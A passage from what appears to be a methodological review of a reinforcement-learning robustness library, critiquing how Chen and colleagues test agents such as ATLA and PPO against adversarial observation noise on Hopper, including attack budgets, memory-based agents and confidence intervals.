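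Elsewhere, the library adds sensor noise to a pushing task and blurs a robot's camera images, but neither change is computed to harm the agent. Its comparison of methods under false observations uses only Hopper, with three kinds of random noise, MAD at ε = 0.02 and 0.05, and no transfer or query attacks. The ATLA agents had trained with a budget of 0.075, so if the budgets use the same scale, MAD used at most two-thirds of it. The library's version of MAD also requires a network without memory, but ATLA with the SA penalty remembers past observations, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they attacked it. That agent had trained for about 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million, so some of its lead may come from longer training.

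The library accounts for variation between training runs better than most evaluations of observation attacks do. Chen and colleagues trained five agents per method and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the agents. Online methods that change how the agent learns, including ATLA, improved on the underlying algorithm by an average of 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 8.3. The library also trains adversaries as part of ATLA, but its observation tests do not use them to attack the finished agents.
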